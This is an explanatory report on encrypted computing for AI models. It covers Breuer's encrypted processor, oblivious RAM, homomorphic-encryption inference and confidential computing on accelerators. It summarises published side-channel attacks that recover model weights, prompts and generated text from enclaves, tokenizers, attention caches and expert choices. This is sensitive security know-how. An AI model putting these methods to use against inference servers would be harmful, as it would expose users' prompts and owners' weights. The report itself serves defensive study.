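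Loops also restrict the offsets. The same code has to work on every pass, so each value must end the pass with the offset it had at the start. The compiler adds instructions that restore the old offsets and move values in memory back to their old encrypted addresses. It has to do the same wherever two paths through the program meet, such as after an if-then-else or a function return.

The hidden values can still form patterns. If a loop keeps adding 5 to a total, the offset hides where the total started, but the hidden values still rise in equal steps, and someone who knows how people write programs will guess that the steps are small. Breuer acknowledges that this could help an attack on the cipher, though only if the cipher is weak against sequences of related numbers. Removing such patterns completely would require programs with no loops or branches.

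The early security results covered only single values, and Breuer concedes in *Compiled Obfuscation for Data Structures in Encrypted Computing* that an attacker has more than that to work with. In a program that adds a number to itself, for example, an observer who knows neither the input nor the output can still be sure that the output is twice the input. Varying the offsets independently breaks that link. *Chaotic Compilation* shows that any j values in a trace have a probability of 1 in 2<sup>32j</sup> of being a particular set of numbers, provided that no two of them are tied by a copy or by a point where paths meet. Each tied pair reduces the entropy by 32 bits.

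### The exact claim

Breuer defines a successful attack as one that discovers the plaintext of user data, or "alters it to order", more often than chance would. The security claim is framed as a game, much like the one cryptographers use for encryption. The operator picks a program and its data. The user compiles them twice, shows the operator both unencrypted versions, then encrypts both and runs them. The operator may watch, interfere and experiment before guessing which is which. The claim is that, if the cipher is secure, the operator will be right exactly half the time.

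The operator learns nothing from the computation beyond what breaking the encryption would give. This means that computing on AES-encrypted data in this way doesn't weaken the encryption, but it doesn't show that AES itself is secure. The theorem Breuer states is also narrower than the game, since it applies to any one word of data, and Breuer calls that result "really trivial". Even a program with no instructions satisfies it, because such a program outputs its encrypted input unchanged.

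The proofs come from the processor's designers, and several are labelled as sketches. The argument about adding 7 is convincing for single values, even against an operator who experiments, because every instruction can absorb the shift. But adding 7 to every value leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the argument doesn't rule out experiments that reveal those differences. The result for j values concerns how the compiler's choices vary between compilations, so it doesn't settle what an operator could learn by rerunning parts of one compiled program on rearranged inputs.

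The assumption that the cipher is secure has to cover its padding, the hashed extra bits that make addresses repeatable. These bits make every other result repeatable too, so an operator who sees the same calculation run twice on the same ciphertexts can recognize the repeat.

Breuer excludes leaks through power consumption and flaws in random number generation, on the assumption that existing defences deal with them. Even within the claim, a good deal remains visible to the operator:

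- the type of each instruction and the registers it uses, since only the constants are encrypted;
- the addresses of the instructions themselves, which the designers leave unencrypted because they follow a predictable sequence and would give an attacker ciphertexts with guessable contents;
- the order in which instructions run, the direction of each branch and the number of times a loop repeats;
- the encrypted addresses that go to memory, including any that recur;
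- the fact that the program has copied a value.

This can be revealing. In one of Breuer's examples, a program looks for changes in satellite photographs of military sites. An observer might be able to tell that it had found a change without knowing what it was.

The operator can also pause the program, rerun it, keep ciphertexts for later study, swap one for another, or wipe the memory. Overwriting a value with zeros destroys the user's data, but it doesn't count as a successful attack because the zeros decrypt to a number the operator can't predict.

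### Might the offsets be enough without encryption?

*Chaotic Compilation* ends with the more speculative idea that the random offsets might protect the data without any encryption. If an unencrypted trace contains a 2, an observer who doesn't know the offset can't tell whether the programmer meant 3, 14 or some other number.

Breuer supports this with a sketch. Suppose an attacker has a method for reading the intended values in time polynomial in n, the number of bits in a machine word. The user compiles the program for larger and larger words, each time writing out its loops and branches in full so that the first e<sup>n</sup> instructions contain none. For large enough n, the attacker runs out of time before reaching the first loop. Everything seen before then carries independent random offsets, so there is no pattern to exploit. The nearest established result is Andrew Yao's 1986 work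 on garbled circuits, which hides the values on the wires of a logic circuit in a similar way.

The sketch is not a practical way to build a system. For a 32-bit machine, e<sup>32</sup> is about 79 trillion instructions, which would fill 316 terabytes at four bytes each. The conclusion is also only that any given attack fails once words are long enough, and Breuer accepts that this guarantees nothing for a particular word length. Simulating longer words on a 32-bit chip would break the first condition on instructions, because the intermediate states of each simulated step would be visible.

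Breuer and Bowen (2019), in *(Un)Encrypted Computing and Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, ask whether the compiler can achieve indistinguishability obfuscation without encryption. This means scrambling programs so that, given two programs that do the same thing, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Their two-page abstract does not answer the question. The proved results all assume a secure cipher.

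### Simulated speed, and two other designs

The speed figures for the KPU come from a simulator that counts every clock cycle, at a nominal 1 GHz. The test was Dhrystone, a small benchmark from 1984 whose scores, in "MIPS", are multiples of the speed of a 1977 minicomputer. Breuer and colleagues report 104 MIPS with AES and 140 with RC2, an older cipher that they used with 64-bit ciphertexts. They equate these scores to those of classic Pentium chips running at 433 and 583 MHz. The simulated processor scored 199 without encryption, so AES reduced its speed by nearly half. A real 1 GHz Pentium M, a later chip, scored between 418 and 1,580 depending on the level of compiler optimization.

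These figures were probably measured without the defences described above. According to the paper, the processor is "planned" to accept the altered instructions, and the benchmark tools were an adapted version of the ordinary GNU C compiler. The speeds therefore appear to be for a conventional instruction set, which is open to the division attack. They are also a poor guide to the speed of programs with large arrays, which the chaotic compiler would slow down.

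HEROIC, the design by Tsoutsos and Maniatakos, never decrypts data. It uses Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two ciphertexts produces an encryption of the sum of the two plaintexts, so the chip can add numbers without a key. It has only one instruction, which subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps if the result is zero or less, so an observer learns nothing from instruction types. To decide whether to jump, the chip looks up the sign of the encrypted result in a table that comes with the program. HEROIC's encryption is deterministic, which keeps the table to a manageable size and gives each address only one ciphertext. This avoids hardware aliasing but lets an observer recognize repeated values. HEROIC's designers assume that the cloud provider is honest but curious.

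HEROIC represents 16-bit numbers as 2,048-bit ciphertexts, and each addition takes 4,000 cycles at 200 MHz, or 20 microseconds. Breuer and colleagues liken that speed to a 25 kHz Pentium's, which would make the KPU about 17,000 times faster. This is a rough estimate because it compares a benchmark score with the time for a single operation. Tsoutsos and Maniatakos report that encryption makes HEROIC 5 to 45 times slower, but their baseline is an unencrypted one-instruction computer.

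Ascend, which Fletcher, van Dijk and Devadas described in 2012, instead computes on plaintext inside a sealed processor that the operator can't inspect or interrupt until the program has finished. Everything that enters or leaves the processor is encrypted. Breuer and colleagues put its slowdown at 12 to 13.5 times, against 10 to 50 per cent for their own models. In return for this slowdown, Ascend also disguises which memory locations a program uses, with a technique called oblivious RAM, and accesses memory on a schedule fixed in advance. The KPU doesn't hide its memory traffic.

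## Does a hidden address conceal which data is being used?

Encrypting an address hides the number, but not the fact that the program has used it before. Suppose a program reads from six addresses, and someone watching the memory sees only their encrypted forms (invented here):

```
address in the program:       12     47     12     9      12     47
address the observer sees:    e81c   03f7   e81c   b65d   e81c   03f7
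```

The observer can tell that the program went to one cell three times and another twice, and in what order, without knowing that e81c stands for 12 or what that cell holds. Which memory locations a program touches, in what order and how often, is called its access pattern.

Hidden deterministic aliasing can't eliminate repeated addresses, because Breuer's programs need them to find their data again, and an observer can use them to track that data. The compiler does move a value to a new cell whenever the program writes to it, which prevents this tracking for data that changes often. But a model's weights don't change while it answers questions, so each weight would keep the same encrypted address for the whole run.

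An observer with a little outside knowledge can learn a lot from a pattern of memory accesses. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) cites an experiment on an encrypted email store in which an observer could infer as much as 80 per cent of the search queries from the accesses alone. An observer who can also submit inputs, as anyone with an account can on most AI services, can learn more. They can record which cells the program uses for each input they send, then identify other people's inputs by matching the cells used against that record.

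### Reading everything to hide one choice

Arrays are a particular problem because the choice of element often depends on secret data. The comparison code described earlier reveals that choice, since its branches are visible and lead to a different load instruction for each element.

Breuer therefore prefers a slower method on the encrypted processor. The program reads every element, multiplies the one it wants by an encrypted 1 and all the others by an encrypted 0, and adds up the results. To read the third element of an array containing 7, 4, 9 and 2, it calculates:

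```
(7 × 0) + (4 × 0) + (9 × 1) + (2 × 0)  =  9
```

The observer sees four reads, four multiplications and a running total, whichever element the program selects. Without the key, they can't tell which multiplier is the 1.

They may still notice that the program has made the same choice twice. The processor's calculations are repeatable, so if the same encrypted index appears again, the encrypted multipliers and the encrypted result will also be the same.

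The number of operations grows in proportion to the size of the array. Each access to an array of about a million elements takes a million reads and multiplications, while the binary tree takes 20 comparisons. *Stronger Lower Bounds for Online ORAM* (2019) calls a scan of the whole memory the "trivial solution" to hiding an access pattern, and cryptographers have spent decades looking for more efficient ones.

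### Moving the data after every access

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides the pattern of memory accesses without reading everything. Goldreich and Ostrovsky first studied it to protect software from piracy. Breuer's paper mentions it only briefly, as a defence against thieves who freeze memory chips to read them after the power goes off. ORAM's formal guarantee, however, concerns someone who watches the memory in use: given any two sequences of requests of the same length, the observer must have no practical way to tell which one produced the accesses they saw.

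According to Stefanov and colleagues, hidden address mapping conceals which data the program is using, when it last used that data, whether it is using the same data again, whether it is working through the data in order, and whether it is reading or writing. It doesn't conceal the timing or number of requests.

The Ascend processor uses their scheme, Path ORAM. A trusted client, such as a processor, stores encrypted blocks of data in an untrusted memory arranged as a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for a few blocks, typically four, and dummy blocks fill any empty places. The client privately keeps a position map, which assigns each block to a random leaf, and a small "stash" for blocks that don't currently fit. Each block must be somewhere on the path from the root to its assigned leaf, or in the stash.

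Suppose the tree has eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7, and the map assigns block 12 to leaf 5. To read or change block 12, the client:

1. looks up leaf 5 in the map and immediately assigns block 12 to a new random leaf, say 2;
2. reads every bucket on the path from the root to leaf 5 and puts the real blocks in the stash;
3. finds block 12 there and reads or changes it;
4. writes the whole path back with fresh encryption, placing each block as far down as its own assigned leaf allows.

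The paths to leaves 5 and 2 have only the root in common, so block 12 goes back into the root bucket if there is room, and otherwise waits in the stash. With this scheme, the six accesses from the start of the section might look like this:

```
address in the program:       12     47     12     9      12     47
path the observer sees:       5      0      2      5      7      3
```

The client requests block 12 three times and reads a different path each time. It also reads path 5 twice, for different blocks. The client uses each random leaf assignment only once, so the observer sees a list of random numbers.

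This is also hardware aliasing, but the client can let the locations change unpredictably because it has a map. Breuer's programs lack one, so their locations have to repeat.

Each access reads and rewrites a whole path. With four blocks to a bucket and about a million blocks in total, the path is roughly 20 buckets long, so the client reads about 80 blocks and writes about 80 back to use one. The position map can also grow too large for the client's private memory. The client then has to store it in a second, smaller ORAM, because looking up block 12 in a map kept in ordinary memory would reveal the request. The second ORAM has its own position map, which may need a third ORAM.

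### Why nobody can make it free

The number of blocks moved grows with the logarithm of the memory size, and for general-purpose ORAM this is close to the best possible. Goldreich and Ostrovsky proved a logarithmic lower limit in their original work, but only for schemes that shuffle blocks around without re-encoding them, and only for a stricter kind of security than most applications need. Larsen and Nielsen, in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, removed both conditions. They proved that the average overhead must be at least proportional to

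```
log(nr / m)
```

where n is the number of blocks, r is the number of bits in each, and m is the number of bits in the client's private memory. If the private memory is much smaller than the whole store, this comes to log n.

The proof relies on the observer being able to count how often the ORAM returns to cells it used earlier. Suppose a program writes a thousand blocks and then reads a thousand. If it reads back exactly what it just wrote, the ORAM has to return to many of the cells it used during the writing. If the ORAM returned to far fewer of them when the program read something else, the observer would notice. So the ORAM must always make about as many return visits as the worst case requires. The same reasoning applies to stretches of two, four, eight and more operations, and each length accounts for a separate set of visits. There are about log n lengths, which gives the logarithm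 in the bound.

The limit applies when requests arrive one at a time and the memory only stores data. It doesn't apply if the memory can also compute for the client, and most schemes that use such memory beat the limit. It also doesn't apply to programs whose whole sequence of requests is known in advance, which includes much of a neural network.

### What a neural network's memory traffic depends on

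In a dense layer, each output is a sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. The program reads every weight in the same order for every input. Breuer's array scan works the same way, with ones and zeros in place of the inputs. An observer who follows the addresses learns the layer's size but nothing about the values, so there is no pattern for ORAM to hide.

The size and arrangement of the layers may be worth hiding too, but they can be inferred from more than addresses. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues recovered the architecture of networks running inside SGX, an Intel trusted execution environment that isolates a single application in an "enclave". They used the time each instruction took and were 93.6 to 97.3 per cent accurate across three software libraries. ORAM does not hide timing, so it would not by itself have prevented this.

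Other parts of a network do process different data differently. Activation functions, which a network applies to each layer's sums, may run different instructions depending on the sum. Table lookups and mixture-of-experts models, both mentioned earlier, read different parts of memory depending on the data.

### Weights recovered through an activation function

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) recovered weights from an SGX enclave. It assumed an attacker who fully controls the operating system, knows the program and the network's layout, can submit any input, and can pause the enclave after every instruction. The attacker can't read the enclave's memory, but can see which 4,096-byte pages the enclave uses.

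The leak was in a standard routine for calculating exponentials, which many activation functions use. The routine handles different ranges of numbers differently. For example, if the input is above about 88.72, the answer is too large to represent, so the routine stops early, after 17 instructions. By counting instructions, the attacker learns which range a neuron's sum fell into. An input that puts the sum exactly on the border between two ranges gives an equation for the hidden weights, and enough of these equations determine all the weights.

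The main test network predicted medical insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, with 1,100 weights and 100 biases (constants added to the sums). The researchers recovered all 1,200 numbers. With about 20 queries per number, or 24,000 in total, the average error was below 1 per cent, although a few numbers were much further off. Earlier attacks that relied on a network's outputs needed around 100 queries per number.

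Deeper layers were harder to recover. An attacker can choose the first layer's inputs, but the second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which some activation functions limit to between 0 and 1. In a second, smaller network, the researchers recovered the first layer and collected plenty of equations for the second, but couldn't solve them because the signs were missing. They didn't try the attack on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and they worked with a few thousand parameters, far fewer than the trillion a large model can have. The study is strong evidence that an enclave can leak weights, but it does little to show that anyone could copy a large model this way.

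Spielman and colleagues also surveyed popular machine-learning software and found that code that didn't leak was often safe only by accident. In one library, ReLU, a simple activation function, leaked when compiled without optimization but not at the usual optimization setting. They prefer to write these routines as cryptographers do, with the same instructions and memory accesses for every input, and they considered ORAM too slow. Limits on the size or number of inputs would slow an attacker. A recent Intel feature prevents the attacker from pausing after each instruction, but some page accesses remain visible.

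Hiding the weights' addresses would not have helped, because the attack tracked which branches the program took in its code. Breuer's processor also leaves those branches visible. If a compiled activation function branched on secret values on that processor, an operator who could also submit inputs as an ordinary user might learn something similar.

### Prompts and outputs recovered through lookups

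Published results for language models mostly concern the text passing through them rather than their weights. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. The tokenizer usually runs on the server's ordinary processor and looks up characters and pairs of fragments in large tables, so the memory locations it reads depend directly on what the user wrote.

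In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that this leak is serious in Intel's TDX, which encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. The host could not read the memory, but it could detect which parts the tokenizer used, and it reconstructed prompts from a single run. On average, the reconstructions were 91.5 per cent similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 per cent for Gemma 3. Intel replied in an announcement, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the protected environment can prevent such attacks if programmers follow Intel's guidance on side channels, which are indirect leaks such as this one.

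The tokenizer is also a fair test of a hidden address mapping that repeats. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical tokenizer arranges its tables in a random order each time the server starts and keeps that order until it restarts. An attacker can find out where each entry is by sending their own prompts. *OTRO* concludes that "hiding the layout gives no real protection". Breuer's mapping would scatter the entries more thoroughly, but it would be just as stable for tables that never change, so the same attack should work.

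Hiding the access pattern is possible but can slow the software considerably. Hornetz and colleagues call the overhead of their ORAM-based tokenizer acceptable, but Lee and colleagues cite slowdowns of 53 to 369 times from that work and call it impractical. Lee and colleagues' own tuned version of a tree-based ORAM made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower, which on average tripled the wait for the first word of an answer. Moving the tokenizer to the accelerator, where the host can't watch its memory, made it 632 times slower.

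They reduced the overhead by using an older scheme, square-root ORAM. It keeps the table in a secretly shuffled order and fetches each entry at most once per shuffle. If the program needs an entry again, it takes it from a private store and fetches a dummy entry from the table, so the traffic looks the same. Reshuffling is slow, but a tokenizer only reads its tables, so the server can keep several copies and reshuffle one while it uses the others. For prompts of realistic length, three of the four models tested began answering as quickly as they did without protection. An observer could still estimate the length of the prompt. Keeping spare copies is practical here because the tables have only a few hundred thousand short entries, but it would be much harder with a large model's weights.

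After tokenization, each token selects a row from a table of weights called the embedding table. *I Know What You Said* (2025) reports that these lookups expose both prompts and answers to a spy program that shares the processor's cache, even if an accelerator does the rest of the work. The model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel, so the spy program gets them in a scrambled order and has to reconstruct the sentence. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes a later leak, which occurs when the software running the model looks up the text for each token the model has produced. Breuer's scan would hide an embedding lookup, but in a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens it would read 200,000 rows to use one.

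Attention can leak information as well. To save time, some models read only the parts of the attention cache that seem relevant to the current token, so which parts they read depends on the conversation. In *SparLeak* (2026), an attacker sharing an accelerator with the victim inferred general properties of prompts with 90.9 per cent success and recovered generated tokens with 87.3 per cent.

### Text recovered from the choice of experts

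*MoEcho* (2025) found leaks in mixture-of-experts models, whose selectable blocks of weights are called experts. The number of tokens going to each expert reveals information about the prompt, and the sequence of experts does the same for the answer.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much text an attacker could recover from a complete record of the expert choices. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that picks 4 of 32 experts at each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to pick 4 experts from 32, so even two layers allow far more combinations than there are tokens in the model's vocabulary. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a second network to turn the choices back into text, and it identified 91.2 per cent of tokens exactly in passages of 32 tokens. A simpler decoder that considered each token separately identified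 63.1 per cent.

These figures assume that the attacker has an accurate record from every layer and many examples from the same kind of model to train on. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't collect the record through a side channel. Random errors in the record made the decoder less accurate but didn't defeat it.

Hiding the experts' addresses behind a fixed mapping would in effect only rename the experts. An attacker could train the decoder on the new names, using prompts whose text they know. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest reassigning the experts' identities periodically, which would force the attacker to work out the names again each time. They also suggest giving every expert a similar workload or adding dummy work, but they haven't measured the overhead of any of these defences.

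## Could the technique run a neural network?

The technique could run a neural network in principle. Running one is mostly multiplication and addition, which Breuer's encrypted processor can do, and a programmer could write the whole calculation in C. But Breuer designed the compiler and processor for modest programs on a single conventional chip, and most of the design assumptions suit a large model poorly.

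### A different kind of chip

According to Breuer and colleagues, changing only a processor's arithmetic unit is, in principle, enough to make it compute on encrypted data. But AI servers do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic note are physically separate from the main processor. The accelerator would need the encrypted arithmetic too. Without it, the main processor would have to send the weights either as ciphertext, which the accelerator couldn't use, or as plaintext, which would expose them.

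Running a neural network is a bigger job. The prototype has room for only one AES unit, which takes up ten stages of the processor's instruction pipeline. One unit is enough because a cache lets the processor skip many encryptions and decryptions. In one test, the cache cut decryptions from 25,995 to 12,326, but that test kept returning to the same few memory cells. A model that activates all its weights reads billions of them for each new token and uses each one once, so a small cache would save very little.

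### Rewriting the software

Breuer's compiler accepts only C, so inference software, which usually mixes Python, C++ and specialized accelerator code, would need to be rewritten. The compiler can't yet handle global data shared between separately compiled parts of a program. Breuer and colleagues could not compile most modern benchmarks because the prototype lacked mathematical libraries and even C's standard printing function. Programs that do arithmetic on the addresses of their own instructions, as compilers do, have to run unencrypted. Many inference frameworks generate accelerator code while they run, so they would have to generate it outside the encrypted environment.

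Declaring where each pointer can point would be relatively easy for the weights, because they sit in large arrays of fixed size and a programmer working on one particular model could name each array. The attention cache is harder because it grows with the conversation, and servers allocate its memory in pieces as requests arrive. The simplest declaration would treat the whole cache as one very large array, but every lookup would then have to search a larger range.

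A general-purpose program that can load many different models, like the one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, would fare worse because it sets its array sizes only when it runs. The compiler would have to use its slowest method, counting up from zero, for every array.

### One matrix of weights

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 2<sup>24</sup> entries, or about 16.8 million. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, it fills 32 MiB (a MiB is 2<sup>20</sup> bytes). On the encrypted processor each weight takes up a 128-bit word, so the same matrix fills 256 MiB, eight times as much.

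At one 16-bit weight per word, a trillion-parameter model would grow from 2 terabytes to 16. Two weights could in theory share a word, since each word has room for a 32-bit number, but Breuer's compiler treats C's 16-bit integers as 32-bit ones. Breuer also prefers to keep short values such as text characters in separate words, because random bits in the rest of the word make the values harder to guess.

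The table that translates addresses also grows. Ordinary hardware can cover the 32 MiB matrix with 8,192 entries, one for each 4,096-byte page. The encrypted processor needs an entry for every weight, and the 128-bit encrypted addresses in those entries take up another 256 MiB. But the table assigns cells in order of first use, which suits a neural network. Weights that a layer reads in sequence end up next to each other, so the processor can fetch them ahead of time.

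The time needed depends on how the program finds each weight. If it computes the index as it runs, as an ordinary loop does, the binary tree takes 24 comparisons. The full scan that Breuer prefers for hiding the choice reads all 16.8 million entries. Multiplying the matrix by one list of inputs uses every weight once, which gives these totals:

| Method | Steps per weight | Steps for the whole matrix | Time at a billion steps per second |
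|---|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | 24 | 403 million | 0.4 seconds |
| Full scan | 16.8 million | 281 trillion | 3.3 days |

These figures assume that the compiler has the array's size in advance, that each comparison or scan step takes one cycle of a 1 GHz clock, and that the processor never waits for memory. They leave out the multiplications in the tree's case, and the work of finding each input, which is also in an array. All of this favours the technique.

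The full scan would be unnecessary for this matrix because a dense layer reads its weights in an order that never depends on the data. A program could therefore avoid lookups entirely by having separate instructions for each weight, with the address built in, but this would take a lot of code. On the prototype, an instruction with an encrypted constant takes 20 bytes, 4 for the instruction and 16 for the constant. Reading a weight takes two of these instructions, so the program would need 640 MiB of code to read 256 MiB of weights. The tree needs the same instructions plus nearly 16.8 million comparisons, for a total of about 960 MiB.

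### Whose key?

Breuer and colleagues aimed first at batch jobs, which are programs prepared in advance, because these repeat their loops a predetermined number of times. Their example is encrypted matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, so the technique suits neural networks well in this respect.

A batch job has one key holder, but inference often involves two parties with secrets: a model owner with weights and a user with a prompt. The processor works with one key at a time, so it can't multiply weights encrypted under one key by inputs encrypted under another. If the model owner holds the key, a computer the owner trusts has to encrypt every prompt and decrypt every answer. That could still hide the weights from whoever runs the server, but users would have to reveal their prompts to the model owner.

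New inputs also require a new compilation. If the compiler gives the weights new random offsets each time, as it does with other data, the owner has to encrypt the whole model again for every prompt. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that means preparing and sending 128 gigabytes. Running the unencrypted model on the trusted computer would be easier, since it is only 16 gigabytes. Reusing one compilation for many prompts would avoid this, but Breuer's security analysis doesn't cover that case.

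### Fifty thousand times slower

The simulated encrypted processor is about as fast as a 1990s desktop computer. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the speed of a current accelerator, the B200, running Llama3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. One B200 took 0.02 seconds to process a 128-token prompt and produce the first token of the answer.

That takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or about a trillion of each. The B200 was therefore doing about 50 trillion of these pairs per second. Even if the encrypted processor completed one pair in every cycle of its 1 GHz clock, it would do a billion per second and need 17 minutes for the same prompt, not counting array lookups.

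Encryption accounts for very little of this gap, since it only halves the simulated processor's speed. Most of the gap comes from comparing one small processor with a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once. Breuer and colleagues hope other engineers will apply their principle to more modern designs, and an encrypted accelerator might be far faster than their prototype. But it would still have to move eight times as much data for each weight. Reading weights from memory often limits the speed of text generation, so even a very good encrypted accelerator could be about eight times slower than an ordinary one.

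### Computing without a decryption key in the machine

Breuer's processor contains the key, so its users have to trust the chip. Homomorphic encryption removes that requirement because the server calculates on ciphertexts using ordinary hardware, and only someone elsewhere with the secret key can decrypt the result. Breuer and colleagues once compared an early version to a Pentium running at 0.003 Hz, because a single operation on one bit took about a second. Homomorphic encryption has become much faster since then.

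Jayashankar and colleagues use a scheme called CKKS, which packs up to 32,768 numbers into one ciphertext at the size they chose. The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts number by number, or rotate the numbers to different positions. It has to build everything else from these operations, so it replaces functions such as exponentials with approximations that use only addition and multiplication.

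Each ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before decryption fails. To continue, the server has to refresh the ciphertext, a slow step called bootstrapping. Processing a 128-token prompt with Llama3-8B takes 5,890 of these refreshes.

The server can't branch on an encrypted value or use it to choose a memory address, so this technique avoids the leaks through branches and lookups that affect other systems. The server can still see the input size and the number of tokens generated.

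With this method, Llama3-8B took 43 seconds to produce its first token on eight B200s, about 2,000 times as long as the unencrypted model took on one B200. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports a speedup of up to 1.24 times over *Cerium* on the same model. Jayashankar and colleagues consider such delays too long for most interactive services but acceptable for work such as searching legal documents or analysing medical data.

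Generating a whole answer is harder, because each token affects the next. The server can send encrypted results to the user, who decrypts them, picks a token and sends it back encrypted, but this takes a round trip for every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that keeps the whole process on the server, selecting each token and retrieving its embedding without decrypting either. The system ran GPT-2 small, which has only about 124 million parameters, on one H100, an older accelerator. Each token took 544 seconds, down from 4,715 before optimization. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take about 15 hours.

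Models that classify text instead of writing it don't need this loop. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.36 minutes per input for one such model, BERT-base, on a single accelerator. Jayashankar and colleagues report 8.8 seconds for the same model on eight B200s.

*MOAI* and *Cerium* both encrypt the user's data but leave the weights in plaintext on the server, so an intruder who controlled the server could copy the model. Multiplying two encrypted matrices is possible, and the attention step already does it, but it takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no rotations, which are among the slowest operations, when it multiplies encrypted data by plaintext weights, but it does need them when both sides are encrypted.

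Memory is another obstacle. Even unencrypted, Llama3-8B's weights take up 112 terabytes in the form CKKS requires. Jayashankar and colleagues compress them to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns, but encryption would probably destroy those patterns.

### The lattice results of November 2026

CKKS relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves very large cases of some of these problems much faster than earlier methods. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the result. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says the algorithm applies to some versions of Ring-LWE, the family of problems behind CKKS. The assessment concentrates on US encryption standards, which the algorithm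 is far from being able to break in practice, and doesn't mention homomorphic encryption.

The algorithm's advantage grows with a number called the ring degree, which gives some reason for concern. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use degrees between 256 and 1,024, much too small for the attack to help. Jayashankar and colleagues use 65,536. It is unclear whether that is large enough to matter, since Ryan notes that other settings also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

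The attack also needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks using ordinary computers. But CIRG expects researchers to improve the quantum attack soon, and mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. Homomorphic encryption remains usable for now, but its long-term security is less certain than it seemed. Breuer's processor doesn't depend on lattices when it uses AES.

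## What does the memory encryption now used for AI protect, and how has it failed?

Breuer's processor and homomorphic encryption both keep data encrypted while a program works on it, and are too slow for most uses of a large model. Confidential computing is much faster because the chips decrypt the data and compute on plaintext. The data is encrypted outside the chips, and the hardware allows only the approved program to access it inside them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer versions of confidential computing, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

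### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a rented server without trusting the company that owns it. The developer can store the weights there as an encrypted file, but the server needs the key to run the model. Confidential computing lets the developer send the key only to approved software running on genuine chips with the protections turned on.

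The software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The program that manages virtual machines, called the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. Processor features that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP prevent this for "confidential" virtual machines. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how NVIDIA's H100 accelerator extends the protection, using patents, experiments and the one part of the software that NVIDIA has made public. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give the company's own account. The sequence is roughly this:

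1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor creates a key for it, encrypts its data on the way to main memory and decrypts the data on the way back.
2. The processor measures the software as it starts, by computing a short fingerprint that would change if the software did.
3. The driver, the software in the virtual machine that controls the accelerator, agrees on secret keys with it.
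4. The processor and the accelerator each produce a signed report of what they are running and how they are configured. This is called attestation.
5. A key-release service compares the reports with the model owner's policy. If they match, it sends the key to the weights.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the journey to the accelerator, and leaves them in an area of memory that the host can see. The accelerator collects and decrypts them.
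7. The accelerator computes on the plaintext weights and returns its results in encrypted form.

The signature on the accelerator's report traces back to a key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. In the check described in *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), the verifier sends a random number that the accelerator must include in its report, so an old report won't pass. The verifier then checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the chip's certificates and compares the report's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

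Attestation shows that the server is running the software the owner approved, but does not assess its quality. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, changing the operating system's kernel, the drivers or the inference server changes the measurements, and someone has to approve the new measurements before the service releases production keys again. An intruder who replaces the inference program with one that copies the weights should therefore never receive the key.

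Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a simpler design where the accelerator obtains the key itself and the rest of the server only relays ciphertext. The main processor would then not need a protected environment. The H100 doesn't work that way, so its security depends on the processor's protections as well as its own.

### Do the accelerators encrypt their own memory?

Gu and colleagues found that the H100 relies on access control and keeps the data in its protected memory as plaintext. It sets aside most of its memory, for example 90 per cent, as a protected region and blocks direct reads and writes from outside. NVIDIA's reason for leaving the data unencrypted is that tapping the memory would be highly impractical. The memory sits in the same package as the processor cores, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. The H100 also erases its memory before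 another customer can use it.

It is less clear whether the newer B200 encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there, but they studied performance and assumed the security. NVIDIA's release notes for its confidential computing software (2025) list encryption between chip and memory for the RTX PRO 6000, a related product with memory chips outside the package, but not for the B200. The B200's memory is inside the package, like the H100's, so the B200 probably relies on access control too.

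Large models also send data between accelerators. Nertney and Mandakolathur say those links are unencrypted on NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and encrypted on Blackwell, which includes the B200. NVIDIA says its next platform, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing across a full rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. The memory inside each package may still be unencrypted even when the connections are encrypted.

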